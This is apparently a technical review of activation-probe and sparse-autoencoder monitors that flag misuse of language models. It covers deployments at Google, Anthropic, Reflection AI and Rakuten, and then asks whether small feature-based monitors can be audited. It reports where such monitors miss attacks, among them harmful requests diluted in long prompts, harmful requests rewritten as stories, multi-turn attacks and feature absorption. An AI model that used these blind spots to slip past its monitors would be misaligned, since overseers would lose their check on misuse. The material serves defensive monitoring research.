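The SAE probe, which used 1,024 features, was an exception and kept improving on the spam task even with twenty times as many positives. Linear probes gained moderately and then levelled off. Attention probes had lower AUROCs when negatives greatly outnumbered positives, but they often had high recall after balanced training. The SAE probe is too large to show whether a probe with only a short list of features would learn from so few examples.

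These results are encouraging for simple concepts, but the tests were easier than real monitoring. The researchers removed cases that the language model itself could not answer correctly, and spam is a familiar concept with many typical words.

### Million-token prompts at Google

Kramár and colleagues trained Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attacks in their training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million. To test the probes on long inputs, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of harmless code.

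A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1 percent of these attacks, because averaging diluted them. An attention probe still missed 87.9 percent. Its weights must add up to one, so each extra token leaves less weight for the others. If a harmful token gets 3,000 times as much weight as an ordinary one, it has 75 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

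The new pooling rules prevent this dilution. Both first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, whose output is y. In the rule called MultiMax, each of H heads has its own direction v, and the score is the sum of each head's highest value at any token:

s = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

The other rule computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. A harmful token is therefore averaged with only nine others, however long the prompt is.

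| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
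| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

MultiMax missed the fewest long attacks, but taking maxima caused more false alarms on harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of these prompts. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this risk, because one odd token is no longer enough to trigger an alarm.

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling rule, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The probe trained on long prompts also missed fewer multi-turn and rewritten attacks. Some of that gain may come from a looser threshold, because false alarms on ordinary short prompts doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes both a suitable design and varied training data. The ten-token probe's trouble with multi-turn attacks fits this conclusion,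 since only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were of that kind.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rewritten attacks by turning each harmful request into a story that still drew a harmful answer. The ten-token probe missed 42.5 percent of these attacks, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when asked to judge the prompts. But on a collection of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4 percent and Flash missed 8.7 percent. The probe and Flash make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them.

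### A second stage for doubtful cases

Google tested its probe in a two-threshold system that sent a prompt to Flash only if its probe score fell between the thresholds. The combined system had a lower error than Flash alone while sending Flash fewer than 10 percent of prompts, and could do so at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

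Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every conversation as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the conversation, and the final decision uses a weighted average of both scores. In a month-long test on production traffic, the probe sent 5.5 percent to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal. It needed about one-fortieth as much computation as running a large classifier on all traffic.

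Anthropic explains that the first stage can raise more false alarms because the user never notices them. In the earlier example, letting the monitor flag 5.5 percent of harmless conversations instead of 1 percent means it catches 84 of the 100 harmful ones instead of 60. Suppose a second stage then flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations it receives and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages would catch 75 harmful conversations and raise about 550 false alarms, while the probe alone, at the 1 percent rate, catches 60 and raises 10,000.

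This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for combining different kinds of monitor. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores and a language-model classifier's agreed less than the scores of two language-model classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run.

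People paid to attack the finished system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five in 569,000, a rate equivalent to 1.7 in 198,000. That difference is too small to show that the newer system is safer, but the results suggest that it can use far less compute without being obviously weaker.

### A probe with a memory

Reflection AI's probe monitors AI agents during long technical tasks. The median session in its test data has about 19,000 tokens, and a session may contain a harmful request, a refusal and then harmless work. The probe updates a small memory at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages and fall again when the danger has passed. It has about 350,000 weights and was trained on more than a million labelled passages.

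The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages at a setting meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a much larger language model reading the text, caught 72.7 percent. The comparison favours the probe because an elaborate procedure using language models labelled both its training data and the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage.

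Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against the unmonitored model. The success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent when they counted only attacks that the probe failed to flag. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

The probe's overhead was low but measurable. When it shared graphics processors with a model serving 64 users at once, the model's output fell by 4.8 percent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the drop in output to 0.6 percent but required five processors instead of four.

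### Personal data at Rakuten

SAE features have succeeded in at least one commercial product. The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses them to find personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to its AI agents. This account comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* by Goodfire, which built the system and so had an interest in a good result.

Privacy rules out training on real customers' data, so the probes were trained on synthetic messages but had to work on real ones. They labelled each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. On English and Japanese messages, SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, especially on real data. Attention probes lost less recall than the other dense probes but still did worse than the SAE probes.

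Most earlier comparisons found the opposite. Goodfire suggests possible reasons including the larger shift from synthetic to real data, a smaller dictionary and the use of Japanese. On English alone, the SAE probes did not beat the dense ones, at least on synthetic data. The choice of classifier may also have mattered. The main SAE and dense probes were collections of decision trees, which split on one input at a time. That suits SAE features better than raw coordinates, which usually mean little individually. But the attention probes did not have this limitation, so it cannot explain the whole difference.

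The SAE probe could use all 32,768 features in the dictionary, so the result isn't evidence that a short list of features is enough. On real data, a fine-tuned text classifier much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the probe or better, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a match.

The system also needs more compute than a probe on the main model would, because it runs Llama-3.1-8B alongside the agent just to produce activations. Even so, it cost between one-tenth and one-five-hundredth as much as a large language model doing the same job with similar accuracy. Once the extra model is running, adding another probe takes almost no more compute.

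### What deployed monitors spend their capacity on

None of these systems limits its probe to a handful of features. Their designers spent extra capacity in different places.

| Monitor | What the probe reads | How it combines tokens | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All layers, linear | Moving average | Classifier on 5.5% of traffic |
| Google | One middle layer, through a small neural network | Highest ten-token window | Language model on fewer than 10% of prompts, in tests |
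| Reflection AI | Activations through a small neural network | Memory updated at each token | None in the tests |
| Rakuten | 32,768 SAE features from a separate model | Labels each token separately | None in the tests |

When Anthropic's probe read all of the model's layers, about 1.4 percent of attacks in a fixed collection succeeded. Every smaller selection of layers did worse. The extra layers added little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

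How well a probe combined tokens affected its performance at Google and Reflection AI. Alfano and colleagues list a similar OpenAI design that passes activations through a small neural network and then pools them with attention. But more elaborate pooling may need more data. Reflection AI's probe did about as well as one without a memory when it had 10,000 labelled passages, and became better at locating the harmful part of a session when it had many more.

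These companies would gain little speed by using fewer features. Much of the delay in Reflection AI's tests came from scheduling and from holding back each token until the monitor had scored it. A monitor with 16 features instead of 350,000 weights would still have both delays.

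## Whether a small monitor is easier to audit

Using fewer features saves little time or computation, so the main argument left for a small monitor is that people can check it. An auditor can rely on a short list of named features only if each label is correct and each feature covers the whole concept its label names. Each feature should reappear if someone retrains the dictionary, because otherwise its label may describe an accident of one training run. The list also has to help the auditor predict which inputs the monitor will get wrong.

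### Labels that pass a test and are still wrong

Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read texts that activate it. They score the label by how well a model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A high score is weak evidence that the feature means anything. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and some of the feature labels still scored highly.

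The test texts can also be too easy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, searched 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B for features that represent a word's first letter. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 percent of these features closely matched their letter. A feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to mean roughly "b near the start". A rule describing such a feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

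A feature's rarity alone can cause a drop like this. Suppose a label fits 95 percent of the tokens that activate a feature and 5 percent of the tokens that don't. On a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of token, F1 is 0.95. On the whole vocabulary, if only 4 percent of tokens activate the feature, F1 is 0.60, because more than half of the tokens that fit the label don't activate it.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a way to measure a feature's coherence without labels. They take pairs of inputs that activate the feature, divide the number of features active on both inputs by the number active on either, and average the result over many pairs. A feature for bird wings should score high, because pictures of wings also tend to activate features for beaks and feathers. In tests on image models, one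 feature that scored 0.05 responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. But the measure uses only inputs that activate the feature, so a feature that activates on half the examples of its concept could score as high as one that activates on all of them.

### How a general feature loses its cases

In a larger dictionary, a feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Feature splitting makes a monitor larger but not necessarily harder to audit, because each resulting feature still has a clear meaning.

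Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", which activated its own feature. The direction of the "short" feature included some of the "starts with s" direction. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for "s" as the word's first letter. Removing everything except the "starts with s" part did not have this effect.

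Absorption happens because SAE training penalises active features. Reconstructing "short" with two features, one for the word and one for its first letter, incurs a larger penalty than using a single feature whose direction is the sum of both. The single feature reconstructs the input equally well, so training favours keeping the general first-letter feature off whenever the narrower word feature is on. In a simulation, a general concept was present in 25 percent of inputs and a narrower one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. The SAE's general feature stayed off whenever the narrower concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general concept.

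A feature for dangerous pathogens could miss a question about smallpox in the same way if the dictionary also had a smallpox feature. All the texts that activated the general feature would fit its label, so reading them wouldn't reveal that it misses smallpox. The best-known pathogens might be the most likely to be missed, because they come up often enough to get features of their own.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger dictionaries and those with fewer active features. A dense probe can avoid the problem because the general direction is still present in h. Logistic regression on the raw activations correctly classified the words that the absorbed features missed.

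Adding the narrower features to the monitor would be a poor fix. In the dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues studied, most of these features represented single words or stems. Each accounted for about 1 percent of a general feature's misses, and together they accounted for 50 to 71 percent. About half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with the right letter, so adding them would also cause false alarms. TopK dictionaries may allow a simpler fix. In those dictionaries, the general feature usually had a positive score on the missed words but was dropped because other features scored higher. A monitor that computes each feature independently, as Tillman and Mossing's did, might recover some of these cases.

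### Correct alarms and missed cases

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SAE features could detect a concept missing from the SAE's training data. They trained SAEs on images from nine classes and left out a tenth, the tench, a kind of fish. They then looked for a combination of learned features that would identify a tench whenever all were active.

With one type of SAE, 94 percent of the images the combination flagged were tench, but the combination found only 61 percent of the tench images. An auditor who reviewed only the alarms would think the monitor worked very well. Requiring every feature to be active probably contributed to the misses, so a monitor that adds up its features might miss fewer tench images.

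In a separate test, the selected features rejected about 98 percent of artificial inputs unlike anything in the image data. These inputs lay in random directions and were probably easier to reject than real images that resemble the concept. Putting more weight on rejecting them raised the error on familiar images from 0.041 to 0.066. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and covering the whole concept are therefore separate properties, so an auditor has to test both.

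Some false alarms are predictable. On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues took the features that were active on every example of a concept and checked which other concept most often activated all of them. The more the two concepts overlapped, the worse the features detected the original one (rank correlation of about −0.74). The method requires labelled examples of the other concepts, so it relies more on testing the monitor's behaviour than on reading its feature names. None of these studies asked people to predict a monitor's mistakes from a list of feature names, although the case for auditing small monitors depends on people being able to do so.

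### Whether the same features come back

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the stricter test to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data.

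| Study | Model | Comparison | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Two random starts | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Two random starts | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 96 random starts | 52% in nearly every run, 10% in almost none |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |

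In the GPT-2 experiment, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. If a monitor used five features picked at random, and each reappeared independently, all five would reappear 24 percent of the time. With 16 features, all of them would reappear 1 percent of the time. The odds are probably better for a real monitor, because the features that reappear fire more often and carry more of the information the model uses to predict text.

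A feature with a good label may not reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and an unrelated meaning. Labels still help predict whether a feature will reappear. Features that rarely reappeared were more often about fragments of words or punctuation, and GPT-5 could tell them from stable ones with 88 percent accuracy from the labels alone.

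A monitor's accuracy also doesn't show whether its features are reproducible. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, probes on a single feature worked about as well with 5 million training tokens as with 500 million, although few of the features matched. Many different features seem able to do the same job, as with the random neurons that detected faulty tool calls.

A monitor can work even if retraining its dictionary would not reproduce the same features, because the dictionary stays fixed while the monitor runs. But when a developer updates the model and retrains the dictionary, much of the old audit may no longer apply. If a feature does not reliably reappear, there is also less reason to think it is a concept the model itself uses. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same directions in every run, which suggests that each SAE divides up the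 same space differently. They also built a dictionary mainly from features that had reappeared across runs, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality, and an auditor should ask for one like it.

### Removing features by hand

The most ambitious use of an audit is to correct a classifier without collecting new labelled data. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, called SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell whether a biography described a nurse or a professor. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor was a man, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

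SHIFT uses the gradient of the classifier's output to estimate how much that output would change if each SAE feature were set to zero. A person then reads the texts that activate the most influential features and decides which features are irrelevant to the task. The researchers set those features to zero inside the language model and can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later showed that a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training, works about as well. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data, overall and for whichever combination of gender and profession scored lowest.

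| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 features at the word-embedding layer removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

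SHIFT recovered nearly all the accuracy that balanced data would have given. But much of the gain came from ten features that respond to individual words, so the task was a poor test of whether people can remove a more abstract cue. Deleting words at layer 4, the layer the original classifier used, gave a lower overall accuracy of 86.5 percent.

Marks accepts that the deletion result makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder problems. He still thinks the method could help where no data can separate a good signal from a bad one. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes, and deleting words would not help there. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

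The result also depends on the dictionary. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with a dictionary specialised for rare concepts, which raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 percent without retraining. Gender is also an unusually easy cue to recognise. When language models judged features or principal components for harder tasks, they rejected some that helped on new data.

### Inspecting a dense probe

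The classifier that SHIFT corrected was itself a dense linear probe. Its builders didn't have to restrict it to a few features to find out what it relied on. An auditor can also break a dense probe's score into features directly. If zᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ its decoder direction, the score is

s = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r + a constant

where r is the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. If only 64 features are active at a token, there are at most 64 terms to read, and the auditor can subtract any that seem irrelevant.

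A dense probe is still not fully transparent. The labels have the weaknesses described above, different texts activate different features, and w·r has no label. That term can matter, because Smith and colleagues' dense probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts when given only the reconstruction.

An even simpler method is to read the texts that a dense probe scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues found this way that a probe for AI-written text had learned to detect a final full stop. Marks sees such results as a reason to give SAEs less credit for finding accidental cues.

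People label SAE features in much the same way, by summarising the texts on which each feature is most active. Before its threshold is applied, each feature is also a dense direction, so a five-feature monitor consists of five dense directions with descriptions. These directions are usually easier to describe than a single dense probe because each responds to a narrower range of texts. A dense probe may combine many cues, and its highest-scoring texts may show only the strongest one.

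A short list of features helps an auditor mainly because it includes everything that can affect the score. If none of the five features responds to formatting, formatting can't affect the score, whereas the auditor of a dense probe would have to think of formatting and test for it. Small monitors are therefore easier to check for cues that shouldn't be there, provided the feature labels are right. They are no easier to check for missed cases, which absorption can make more common. Finding missed cases takes examples of the harm collected without using the monitor, and a dense probe can be tested on the same examples.
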